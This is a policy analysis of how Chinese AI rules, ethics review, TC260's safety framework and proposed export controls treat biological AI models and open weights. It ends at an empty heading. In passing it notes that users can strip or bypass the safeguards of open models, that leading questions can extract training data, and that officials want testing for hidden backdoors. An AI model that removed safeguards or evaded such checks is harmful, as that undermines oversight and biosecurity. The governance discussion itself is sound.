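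An earlier draft told organisations to set up AI ethics committees only "where conditions permit". AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) points out that the final version dropped this phrase. Article 9 refers back to the 2023 measures, under which an organisation's duty to set up a committee depends on whether its research is sensitive. Not every AI company therefore needs one, although some commentary concludes otherwise.

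The biggest practical change is the creation of service centres, which can review projects for organisations that have no suitable committee. A developer with no employer must use one if the measures cover the project. The centres matter for biology because many useful models come from small teams. A centre can also carry out the second, expert review, but not for a project it has already reviewed.

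Reviewers consider six subjects: human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. Misuse by outsiders is not on the list, though a committee could discuss it under well-being, where it weighs a project's risks against its benefits. But applicants have to describe the risks of the "expected application" of their technology, and the makers of a gut-bacteria model don't expect it to be used for a weapon. A rushed applicant could answer every question on the form without considering misuse.

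Two of the review criteria are difficult to meet if the developer releases the model's weights. Reviewers ask whether the developer has a plan for continuous monitoring and whether logs make the system traceable throughout. A developer can monitor and log a hosted model but not downloaded copies. A strict committee could therefore recommend a hosted service, though a lenient one could accept records of how the developer trained and tested the model.

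The rules' effect will depend largely on how officials and reviewers apply them. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that the industry ministry started an ethics review pilot in May in provinces with national AI pilot zones. AI Safety in China reports that two state-linked institutes plan supporting standards on risk assessment and reviewers' skills. A committee of software engineers and lawyers is unlikely to notice that a training set contains data on dangerous viruses, so it would help to require a biologist on committees that review biological AI projects.

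### Does review cover publication or only the research?

Ethics review is built around projects, but it also covers some aspects of publication. Under Article 9 of the 2023 measures, an applicant must state in what form the team will announce its results. The Wuhan group would therefore have to tell its committee about the planned upload, if it applied for review. The committee could approve the research on condition that the weights stayed private. Article 20 would require the group to report a decision made after approval to release the weights openly, if that decision might have altered the risks.

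The review criteria in Article 15 cover the value of the research, the treatment of participants and animals, data security and the reliability of algorithms, but set no standard for publishing results. A committee that wanted to stop an upload would have to rely on the general requirement that risks be reasonable relative to benefits.

The rules for research on people go a little further. In February 2023, the National Health Commission and three other bodies issued the *涉及人的生命科学和医学研究伦理审查办法* (2023), separate measures that cover studies using human samples or health data. Zhang Niu and Zhang Haihong (2025) report in a Chinese medical ethics journal that these measures added requirements on the release of results to the criteria for approval. A hospital that trained a model on patients' genomes would have to meet those requirements. As with the rules on human genetic resources, a model of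 human DNA gets more scrutiny than a model of viruses.

Republishing a finished model may escape review altogether, because an account that only hosts a copy of Evo 2 has no research plan to submit and no results of its own to announce. By contrast, OneScience-Sugon did some technical development when it adapted AlphaGenome to Chinese chips, and a committee could in principle have examined that work.

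A guide issued by Chongqing's science and technology bureau in December 2024 goes further, adding the management, development, supply and use of AI to the activities that need ethics review. Posting weights for others to download could well count as supply. But the guide applies only within Chongqing, so it does not cover BGI in Shenzhen or Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou.

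## How do China's AI rules treat biological risk?

China's binding AI rules mostly regulate online services and the content they give the public. They almost certainly do not require developers to notify anyone before posting a protein or genome model for download. Biological weapons are covered instead in the AI Safety Governance Framework, an advisory catalogue of risks that TC260 has published every September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. In the first version, TC260 listed the danger and asked developers to keep sensitive weapons data out of training. That request could apply to a genome model, but most of what TC260 and the CAC have written about biology fits chatbots better.

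### Does a genome model need a filing?

The main binding text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. The measures apply to services that use generative AI to produce text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop the technology without offering such services to the public.

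Article 17 requires a provider to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service can shape public opinion or mobilise people. A chatbot that anyone can use normally meets that test, so its maker has to deal with the CAC.

BGI would have a good argument that the weights of Genos-m, its model of microbes, do not meet any part of the test. Offering weights for download is hardly a service, because the person who downloads them runs the model. The model returns lists of numbers or DNA letters, which an official might, at a stretch, call "other content", but nobody can sway public opinion with a gene sequence. BGI also offers Genos as a service through its own cloud. If that cloud is open to the public, some of the general duties might apply, though the filing duty would still be hard to trigger.

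The measures do affect biology through chatbots. Whoever runs a service is responsible for what it generates and must keep out content that the law forbids, such as the promotion of terrorism. An official could treat instructions for making a pathogen as forbidden content. If a company also publishes the weights of its language model, the measures cover answers from the company's own chatbot but not from a copy that someone else runs, unless that person offers the copy to the public in China.

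The CAC has been in little hurry to fill such gaps. When version 2.0 of the framework came out in 2025, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* noted that the agency had not rushed to issue new binding rules since the generative AI measures. Instead, it kept its influence through TC260's yearly updates.

### The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law

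The NPC Standing Committee added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. Under the article, in force since January 2026, the state supports AI research and computing infrastructure, improves ethical norms, and strengthens risk monitoring and safety supervision. The newsletter AI Safety in China concludes that the article creates no new obligations for developers and is mainly a policy signal. It describes the change as part of a strategy of adding AI provisions to existing laws rather than passing a separate AI law.

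A ministry needs grounds in a higher-ranking text before it can impose a duty, and the CAC could still cite the clause's passage on safety supervision to justify a rule on releasing models. The wording is so general, however, that it would be weak grounds for requiring a licence. A dedicated law would provide stronger grounds, and one may be coming. According to NDTV's *Explained*, a Chinese foreign ministry official told a UN meeting in the summer of 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

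### Version 1.0: weapons for non-experts

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) places biological weapons under the misuse of "dual-use items and technologies". TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skills non-experts need to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The same entry covers cyber weapons.

A table at the end of version 1.0 pairs each risk with technical countermeasures. To counter the misuse of dual-use technology, TC260 recommended limiting a service to what its users need, cutting features that people might abuse, and improving the tracing of AI systems' end use. All three measures depend on someone running the model for its users and being able to see what they do with it.

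TC260 also asked developers to exclude sensitive data in high-risk fields, including biological weapons, from training. The table pairs this measure with improper or poisoned training data and with data leaks, rather than with the weapons risk. The most useful measure for an open model therefore appears as a matter of data quality. This may be an accident of drafting, since TC260 sorted its countermeasures partly by the component they act on.

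In version 1.0, TC260 encouraged the open-source release of AI technologies as part of supply-chain security, because it feared that other countries would cut off chips, software and tools. The closest it came to a warning about open source was in an entry on model reuse, where it noted that security flaws in a widely used model may carry over to models built on it.

### Version 2.0: knowledge that escapes control

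TC260 released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025. The new version kept the first version's structure but refined its risk classification and added principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

The passage on weapons became more specific. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that TC260 now warned of a "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Extremists and terrorists might get that knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds documents for a language model to use in its answer. Sheehan and Singer regard this as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that AI models are trained on dual-use knowledge.

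Sheehan and Singer cite the exclusion of sensitive training data as one of the proposed countermeasures, but TC260 had used almost the same words a year earlier. Excluding such data also doesn't address the new worry very well, because retrieved documents come from outside the model. A language model trained on carefully filtered data could still summarise a dangerous paper that its search tool had found. Preventing this would require filtering the search or having the model refuse.

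Version 2.0 also added biology as a research ethics issue. TC260 wrote that AI would create new ethical risks in sensitive fields such as biology and genetics as biological information became more accessible. The ethics passages of version 1.0 had covered discrimination, social order and the loss of human control.

The treatment of open models changed most. Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks from open weights, and attribute it to the rapid spread of open models from Chinese developers. TC260 warned that defects could spread from a published model to others, and that open models would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Its countermeasure, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying, was to strengthen the assessment of how security flaws spread.

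It is also the wrong assessment for biology. A genome model that designs a working virus is doing what its developers trained it to do, so there is no flaw to find. An assessor would have to ask how capable the model is and whether the public should have that capability.

### Version 3.0: safeguards that users can remove

TC260 published version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. The drafters included the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technical support centre, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

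The biggest change is about AI agents. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV's *新闻1+1* (2026) that AI had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. An agent's online actions can now affect the physical world, so the new version lists the risks of agents and of robots separately.

The passage on open models in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), an official Chinese text, is the most relevant to biology. It is part of an entry on unreliable safety mechanisms, which also criticises closed models because their makers design the safeguards alone and outsiders struggle to audit them. For open models, TC260 warns that people may remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and that nobody can repair every copy after release. But this warning is about models that have safeguards, and few biological AI models do.

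Another entry could matter for models trained on human genomes. TC260 notes that a model's parameters contain knowledge and sensitive information from its training data, which attacks or leading questions may extract. An official who wanted to treat some model weights as human genetic information could cite this entry, although an advisory text on AI cannot determine what the rules on genetic resources mean.

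TC260 also called for work on shared guidelines for responding to catastrophic AI risks, a goal not among the principles of version 1.0. The official coverage does not explain what this means for biology. Neither Xinhua's notice nor a CCTV report republished on a state radio website, CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), mentions biological weapons or whether TC260 changed the passage on weapons knowledge. This omission is not evidence that TC260 dropped the passage, because the notice is only a few paragraphs long and both accounts describe the framework in general terms.

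Grading could matter more than any single entry. TC260 wants to grade AI risks by a system's application, level of intelligence and scale of use, and match the measures to the grade. A commentary on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, describes five grades, with detailed rules to follow for each sector.

A biological AI model might get a low grade under this system. Genos-m, for example, cannot act on its own and appears to have few users. A higher grade would have to come from its application, but its stated applications are medical. The scale of use is also a poor measure of biological risk, since one skilled person with one copy could cause harm.

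### What the CAC said about biology in September 2026

Two weeks before version 3.0 came out, a CAC official spoke publicly about AI and biology. The official's words were milder than the title of the next brief in Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks", which might suggest a warning about biological weapons.

At a press conference on 1 September, Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, listed misuse as the fourth of five kinds of AI risk. According to Guangming Online's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), she said AI had lowered the barrier to entry in fields with high ethical risks, such as biology and genetics, which might lead to breaches of the basic limits of research ethics. She made this point in part of one sentence, between mentions of harmful online content and job losses.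 Global Times' English account, *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*, gives the same meaning.

In the reported remarks, Wang did not connect biology to weapons or open weights. Breaches of research ethics could include an amateur working with dangerous microbes, but the phrase describes creating gene-edited babies at least as well. Version 2.0 had already linked wider access to biological information with ethical risks a year earlier.

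It is still notable that the CAC included biology in a short public list of AI risks. The Biosecurity Law does not name the CAC as a member of the national coordination mechanism, and the agency could have left the subject to the health and science authorities.

### Which models do the passages describe?

Few of these passages specify a type of model, so the answers below depend on how the described risk or measure would work.

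| Passage | Language models that pass on knowledge | Biological AI models that design molecules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-experts could make biological weapons (1.0) | Yes | Partly, because "design" fits but most users still need expertise |
| Exclude sensitive weapons data from training (1.0 and 2.0) | Yes | Yes, if pathogen sequences count as sensitive |
| Trace the end use of AI systems (1.0) | Only if hosted | Only if hosted |
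| Terrorists could obtain knowledge through retrieval (2.0) | Yes | No |
| AI creates ethical risks in biology and genetics (2.0) | Yes | Arguable |
| Users can remove the safeguards of open models (3.0) | Yes | Only for the few that have safeguards |
| AI lowers the barrier to biological research (CAC, 2026) | Yes | Arguable, and stronger if an agent runs the model |

None of the passages clearly describes an expert using a protein or genome model to design something that experts could not design before. Version 1.0 comes closest because it uses the word "design", but it refers to design by non-experts. A focus on knowledge is natural for a cybersecurity committee whose members have spent years on chatbots, but it leaves the frameworks weakest on the risk most specific to biological AI models.

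### Could a developer follow the framework anyway?

The university group in Wuhan that has a genome model of bacteria and viruses could use the framework as a checklist, but it would have to decide what "sensitive data" means. The genomes of viruses that infect people are an obvious candidate. Genes that make bacteria resistant to antibiotics are a harder case, because hospitals need models that recognise them. Version 1.0 of the framework does not list species or sequences, so two groups could both claim to have excluded sensitive data after removing very different things.

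The group could trace the model's end use only by keeping the weights and offering the model as a service. TC260 did not recommend this in version 1.0, which encourages open-source release.

The advice to developers is more helpful. TC260 recommended expert evaluations and ethics reviews, regular safety tests with defined objectives, and written test reports. It also wanted developers to tell users about prohibited uses. The Wuhan group could do all of this before the upload, and could easily add a line about prohibited uses to the model page, which the Genos-m page lacks. But the advice again lacks detail about biology, and nobody has told the group which tests to run or which result should make it reconsider.

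TC260 also proposed in 2024 that the state register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacity reached a certain threshold, or that were used in particular sectors. A threshold based on computing power would cover the largest language models but miss most biological models. To include those, TC260 would need to list biology as one of the sectors.

### How advice becomes a standard

TC260, the committee that writes the framework, also writes technical standards, so it can act on its own advice. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, it released a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out the framework. Sheehan and Singer report that standards on labelling AI-generated content had taken effect by October. Ten days after publishing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard on grading risks.

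The next steps depend on whether the standard is mandatory, although a regulator or customer may also ask for compliance with a recommended standard. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn this kind of guidance into binding standards and other regulatory tools much faster than the United States would.

Officials can move quickly, as they have on AI agents. Agents only became common in 2025, according to Wang Lihong. In May 2026, the CAC, the state economic planner and the industry ministry issued a policy telling developers to better detect and block improper behaviour by agents. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that China has since begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety.

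Biological weapons have been in the framework since 2024, but no comparable standard on biological misuse has come to light. The standards that observers discuss cover labelling, risk grading and agents. In September 2025, TC260 also issued guidelines that classify AI security incidents and set out emergency responses to them. A standard on biology may still be in preparation. TC260's working group on AI safety discussed 16 proposed national standards in Shanghai in May 2026, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026), but the public summary does not list them.

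A standard on biological models would have to define sensitive data, choose tests and decide who checks the results. Even the simpler parts of AI testing are unfinished. In the CCTV report that CNR republished, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's technical support centre, said that China urgently needed regular professional testing for polluted training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines company self-assessment, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. That system could also work for genome models if the third party employed biologists.

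### What companies have promised

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary AI safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for serious risks, protect data and infrastructure, be open about what their models can and cannot do, and support safety research. One signatory, DeepSeek, publishes the weights of its language models, so signing was evidently compatible with open release.

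The promise to test models is the most relevant one for biology. Companies usually test a chatbot by red teaming, in which staff try to provoke dangerous answers. A protein model doesn't refuse requests, so its developer would need to test something else, such as how well it can redesign a toxin. The commitments were written for general AI developers and let each company decide what to test. They also don't cover the many biological AI models from universities and small firms, which never signed them.

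Hu Naying, an official close to the process, has hinted that promises are not enough. She works on AI safety at CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry. In Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026), she calls for China to carry out its risk-management standards and industry commitments so that safety requirements do not "stay on paper". Her article is about agents that exceed their authority. She wants independent testing before the release of highly autonomous models, and management graded by a model's capability and potential harm. Such grading would suit biological models better than grading based partly on the number of users.

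### A roadmap or a statement of intent?

Sheehan and Singer think the frameworks are mainly for a domestic audience, and see them as a roadmap that standards bodies, ministries and developers can act on. TC260 released version 2.0 during China's cybersecurity week, although the UN General Assembly a week later would have been a better venue for diplomacy. Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology whom Sheehan and Singer quote, considered the discussion of extreme risks, including weapons of mass destruction, one of the most important updates in version 2.0.

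The framework can also influence companies before it becomes law. Wen told CCTV that it is not mandatory, but that regulators can measure companies against it and that companies which follow it will earn more trust from consumers. Both incentives are weaker for a laboratory that gives away a genome model than for a chatbot company, because no regulator regularly inspects the laboratory's AI work and scientists choose a model mainly for its accuracy.

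The more sceptical reading is based on the rules China has made binding. According to Sheehan and Singer, the main purpose of the country's binding AI rules has been to control politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. Their article counts nearly thirty risks in version 2.0, and a risk can stay on such a long list for years without anyone acting on it. The labelling standards, the clearest example of advice becoming a rule, are about online content.

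Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, also left biology out when he listed six AI risks in a CAC-linked magazine in September 2026. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* reports that he put political security first, followed by cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign technological monopoly, disruption of social governance and changes in warfare.

But content control does not explain the rules on agents, which deal with software that exceeds its permissions. Officials seem to have written those rules in response to products that millions of people were adopting and a series of well-publicised incidents. Biological AI models have had no comparable adoption or incidents. I think the roadmap reading is right for content and agents, but the passages on biology are still closer to a statement of intent.

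That could change quickly, because TC260 already has the basic idea and would mostly need to add detail. The clearest sign of change would be a definition of "sensitive data" that named particular groups of viruses or toxins. Developers could apply that definition before training, and an inspector could compare it with the list of genomes a laboratory had used.

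## Does China restrict the release of open weights?

China does not ban the publication of model weights, and its leaders have encouraged open release. In October 2026, however, the commerce and science ministries proposed requiring export licences for the weights of the country's most advanced AI models, and ordered exporters to register in the meantime. The proposal was still a draft in early December. Nearly all biological AI models are far too small to meet its size thresholds. A separate entry would ban the export of certain methods for altering pathogens, and might cover a model built for that purpose.

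### Why the state has favoured open weights

Open weights help AI spread quickly within China, because a factory is more likely to try a capable model if it can download it for free. The State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025 set a target of more than 70% adoption for AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and called for a stronger open-source ecosystem. According to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), open weights also appeal to ministries, banks and the armed forces because these institutions can run a model offline, train it further on classified data, and keep using it whatever its maker does.

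American chip controls have also pushed Chinese companies toward publishing their weights. Cheung and Wang cite DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng, who told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was about two years behind. A company that publishes its weights gets help from developers around the world, who improve the model on their own computers. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their hardware to a published model without waiting for its owner, as OneScience-Sugon did when it moved AlphaGenome to Hygon chips.

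The third reason is influence abroad. Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and developers have built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing whom Cheung and Wang quote, expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept the technical standards that come with them. The companies also have a commercial motive. A product director at Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, said that American customers wouldn't trust a Chinese company's online service, so Zhipu had to offer models they could run themselves.

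These reasons only partly apply to biological AI models. A protein model takes little compute to train, so releasing it openly does little to offset a chip shortage, and governments are unlikely to build public services on one. The state's support for open biology models seems to come more from ordinary science policy and a general habit of openness that grew out of releasing language models.

### Xi's speech and the talks with companies

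Xi Jinping urged his audience at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but also warned about the pace of AI's advance, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). The day before, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, a language model that briefly topped a coding leaderboard. On the eve of the speech, 29 countries had signed the founding agreement of a World AI Cooperation Organization, through which China intends to share AI with developing countries.

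Other parts of the government were more cautious. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the planning ministry linked open-source sharing to compliance systems, and that a standards body began drafting rules on how developers release and reuse open models.

Reuters reported in early July that the commerce ministry had led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open. The report relied on three unnamed people, two of whom said that the scope was still under discussion and that any limits might apply only to future models. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, a newsletter article published the next day, called the report suggestive but not conclusive. It added that China already had the power to limit open releases and had not used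 it, which implied that officials did not yet consider the security risks serious enough.

The talks turned out to be preparation for the export proposal. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026), a report on a commentary by the state broadcaster's account Yuyuan Tantian, departments had started work on the proposal in the first half of the year and changed parts of it after companies objected. The topics of the meetings suggest that officials were worried about losing valuable technology as well as about misuse. Cheung and Wang report that officials raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

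### A scale from free release to none

Chinese legal scholars had meanwhile been working out what they call tiered governance, in which the rules for publishing a model become stricter as the model becomes more sensitive. Chen Bing of Nankai University set out one version in May 2026, at a roundtable held by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court. His scheme, as Cheung and Wang describe it, has three levels:

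- Developers of basic and general-purpose technology would file a record with a regulator and publish.
- Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and would be subject to export controls.
- Technology that bears on national security would in principle stay closed, or would be opened only within a strictly controlled scope.

Another scholar, Huang Li, addresses biology directly in her proposal for a negative list of models whose weights nobody may publish. The list would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to synthesise the components of biological or chemical weapons. A state social science fund supported her research, but that doesn't make her proposal government policy.

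Huang's test has the advantage of being based on what a model can do. Its wording could cover a chatbot that explains a synthesis route, and perhaps a protein model that redesigns a toxin. But "could help" is a low threshold, and taken literally it might cover a textbook-level chemistry model. Someone would have to decide how much help is too much and test models against that limit before release. Otherwise, a negative list would leave developers unsure what it covers, as does TC260's advice to exclude "sensitive data".

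Cheung and Wang also interviewed a senior engineer at Zhipu, who thought that publishing even the largest Chinese models changed little. He argued that most people lack the computers to run such models at a threatening scale, and that the United States, which has the computers, already has better models. This argument is reasonable for a language model with two trillion parameters, but it fails for biology, where Genos-m, BGI's model of microbes, runs on a single consumer graphics card.

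### What the October proposal controls

On 16 October 2026 the two ministries published Announcement No. 48, a proposed revision of China's catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted. It would add 40 technologies: 23 in AI, five in biomedicine and 12 in solar power. The revision would prohibit the export of 14 of these and require a licence to export the other 26. The public could comment until 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes the changes as proposed.

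The announcement is based on the Foreign Trade Law and the State Council's regulations on technology trade. These higher-ranking texts give the commerce ministry clear grounds to require permission before a Chinese developer sends model weights abroad. The other regulators of biology and AI lack such clear grounds.

The table lists the entries most relevant to models and to biology, based on the summary in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The last column is an assessment of how each entry would apply.

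| Proposed entry | Treatment | Would it cover a biological AI model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core technology, including weights, of models above a size, computing or ranking threshold | Licence | Not by size; possibly by ranking |
| Large models trained on China's "important data" and provided as services | Licence | Possibly, if trained on unpublished Chinese genomes |
| Large models trained on China's "core data" and provided as services | Ban | Only if officials classed the training data as core |
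| AI that generates malicious code and evades defences | Ban | No |
| Gain-of-function modification and directed serial passage of pathogens | Ban | Perhaps, if built for that work |
| Ownership of proprietary platforms for cell and gene therapy or siRNA drugs | Ban | Only as part of a platform that is sold |

The AI entries include a ban on dangerous cyber tools but none on tools that help design a biological weapon. Biological danger appears only under biomedicine, in a single entry about pathogens. The proposal therefore adopts part of the scholars' tiered scheme but omits the biological item on Huang's negative list.

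The commerce ministry said in published answers to journalists that the need for a licence depends on whether restricted technology moves out of China. A foreign customer may use a restricted model through a website, an app or an online interface without a licence, because the weights stay with the company. Installing the model on a customer's computers abroad counts as an export. A company that runs the model on its own cloud abroad may qualify for simplified treatment.

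### Do published weights need a licence?

The proposal would require developers to get an "automatic licence" before publishing restricted AI technology for the first time. The ministry says it would grant the licence more or less as soon as the developer reports the export. Technology already in the public domain, through open-source release or academic papers, would be outside the controls. A company with a new model of 2.4 trillion parameters would therefore apply before uploading the weights, and anyone could copy them freely afterwards.

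An automatic licence gives the state advance notice of a release, but the ministry has not linked the licence to any safety test. The application would show officials the model's size and maker, but not whether the model could design a toxin.

The simplified treatment covers only restricted technology, so a company could not get an automatic licence to publish a prohibited AI system. The public-domain exclusion, however, applies to the whole AI category, so once such a system was online, lawfully or not, the catalogue would apparently no longer control further copies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that, as a related side effect, companies have an incentive to rush out large models before the final rules arrive.

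Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before they transfer any of the 40 technologies to a foreign owner, license domestic technology for use abroad, or pass control of it to a foreign entity. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) cites licensing model weights as an example of the second case. Posting listed weights under an open licence such as MIT or Apache seems to qualify. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases.

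In the first cases, DeepSeek and the language-model company MiniMax registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing within a week, according to a Yuyuan Tantian commentary that etnet reported. Yuyuan Tantian is a state media account and has an interest in making the system look harmless, but DeepSeek did publish DeepInfer, software that runs AI models more efficiently, four days after the announcement.

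Concordia AI (2026) argues that China's new AI export controls do not end open-weight releases, and the text of the controls supports this. The ministries excluded public technology, promised simplified licences for open releases, and said that most AI technology would remain free to export. If they had wanted to stop open-weight releases, they could have listed frontier models as prohibited exports.

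Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to treat the exclusion and the automatic licences as exemptions already in force, because both are still in draft. It is also unclear how an automatic licence for technology would work. Colville's explainer on the controls, in the newsletter issue *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, finds no precedent for one. China has used automatic licences for imported goods since 2004, and those usually take ten working days. A similar wait would be a small nuisance for a company. The need to apply would be a larger change, because developers previously needed no permission and the ministry could later take longer to respond or refuse.

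### Could the proposal reach a biological AI model?

The first entry in the table covers a model's core technology if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's leading models. No released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk, and only four released since mid-2024 met the parameter threshold. All four came from makers of general-purpose language models.

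The biological models are far below both thresholds. xTrimoPGLM has 100 billion parameters, a twentieth of the parameter threshold, and Genos-10B has a two-hundredth. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation at six calculations per parameter for each letter of training data. Genos-10B trained on 2.2 trillion letters, which gives about 1.3 × 10²³ calculations, less than one seven-hundredth of the computation threshold. The true figure will be lower if only part of the model handles each letter.

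The ranking condition is looser. A model qualifies if mainstream testing organisations or large industrial platforms rank it in the global top ten for overall performance, specialised abilities, number of user requests, safety, training efficiency or other measures. According to ChinaTalk, a top-ten place on one narrow measure might be enough. A Chinese protein model that did well in a recognised international contest could then need a licence, if officials accepted it as a "large model". BGI's own comparisons, in which Genos-m came first at recognising resistance genes, would probably not count, because a developer is not an independent testing organisation. A model that qualifies could still get an automatic licence for open release.

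China could also restrict open weights through its rules on training data. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the CAC defines important data broadly, as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Officials already restrict the transfer of Chinese genomes to foreigners, and they might well classify a large collection of these genomes as important data. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe two exceptions. A developer may use important data for up to 0.1% of the training set if it also meets conditions such as preventing the model from reproducing the data. Data that the public can lawfully obtain are also exempt.

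A genome model could hardly qualify for the first exception, since it learns almost entirely from genomes. The second would exempt the original Genos models if BGI's account of public training data is complete. The biological AI model most likely to need a licence is therefore one trained on unpublished genomes from a Chinese hospital or biobank. However, the entry refers to models that provide services, and it isn't clear how that applies to a laboratory that only posts a model's weights. Like the human genetic resources rules, the entry would not cover a model of viruses.

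The pathogen entry covers gain-of-function work, which gives a microbe a new or stronger ability, such as infecting a different host. It also covers serial passage, in which researchers grow a microbe through a series of hosts or cell cultures so that it adapts. The commerce ministry justifies the ban on the grounds that pathogen technology is directly connected to human health and national biosecurity. National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) finds that none of the carve-outs for drug platforms and products applies to the ban.

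It is unclear what the entry covers, even for laboratory methods. Akin's English summary applies "gain-of-function" to genetic modification, while National Law Review applies it to passaging and refers to "specified" modification of pathogens. Whether the entry covers software depends on whether a model can count as a technology for modifying a pathogen. A program trained to propose mutations that help a particular virus infect human cells would be a strong candidate. A general genome model would not be, because predicting DNA sequences has many uses and the entry describes only one activity.

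The ministries announced the public-domain exclusion for AI technologies but not for biomedicine. A developer whose model fell under the pathogen entry might therefore be unable to claim the exclusion by showing that similar tools are already online. The developer could argue that the model belonged under AI, and the text gives no rule for choosing between the categories. Until the final catalogue takes effect, the announcement itself requires only registration for the pathogen technology, although older controls on dual-use biology may still prohibit the export.

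### The older export rules

The catalogue that the ministries want to revise is already binding. In a 2020 explanation, the commerce ministry defined technology export as the transfer of technology out of China through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. An exporter of restricted technology must first ask the provincial commerce department for a letter of intent, which can take 30 working days. The exporter then negotiates and signs a contract, and waits up to 15 more working days for the licence. If the technology is freely exportable, the exporter only has to register the contract afterwards.

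This procedure is designed for transfers to a buyer, but a group that posts weights on Hugging Face has no counterparty or contract. The group may reasonably doubt that giving weights away is "trade". But the definition also includes "other" forms of technology transfer, so an official could disagree. The older text doesn't settle whether publication is a kind of export, but the October proposal treats it as one by offering automatic licences for open-source releases.

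The catalogue has long covered software. Until 2020 it restricted the export of firewall software, and that year the government added algorithms while the US government was trying to force the sale of TikTok. The biological technologies that the ministry mentioned in 2020 were mostly agricultural and industrial. The ministry removed vitamin fermentation and a poultry vaccine from the lists and added cashmere goat breeding. The July 2025 revision, translated in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), added battery manufacturing. None of these changes concerned the design of biological sequences.

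Dual-use technologies fall under a different system, according to the 2025 notice of revision. The Export Control Law of 2020 and a list of controlled items govern that system. China has restricted exports of dangerous pathogens, toxins, and related equipment and technology since 2002. The law treats technical data about a controlled item as part of the item, so a protocol for growing a listed virus may need a licence. A genome model contains no protocol, and its link to any one listed virus is weak unless it has been specially trained. The 2026 licensing catalogue for dual-use items also follows the customs tariff, which suits physical goods better than digital files.

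The law's catch-all provision could matter more than the list. Under Article 12, an exporter needs a licence for unlisted goods, technologies or services if it knows or should know, or has been notified by the authorities, that they may be used for weapons of mass destruction or terrorism. A university that publishes a general protein model could say that it knows of no such use, but not after the ministry has notified it of the risk. In principle, China can already demand a licence for a specific dangerous genome model without first updating the list, provided that the authorities learn of the model in time and treat the upload as an export.

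The October proposal expressly excludes AI technology already in the public domain, but the Export Control Law has no such general exception. Individual entries on a control list may have their own exceptions.

### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

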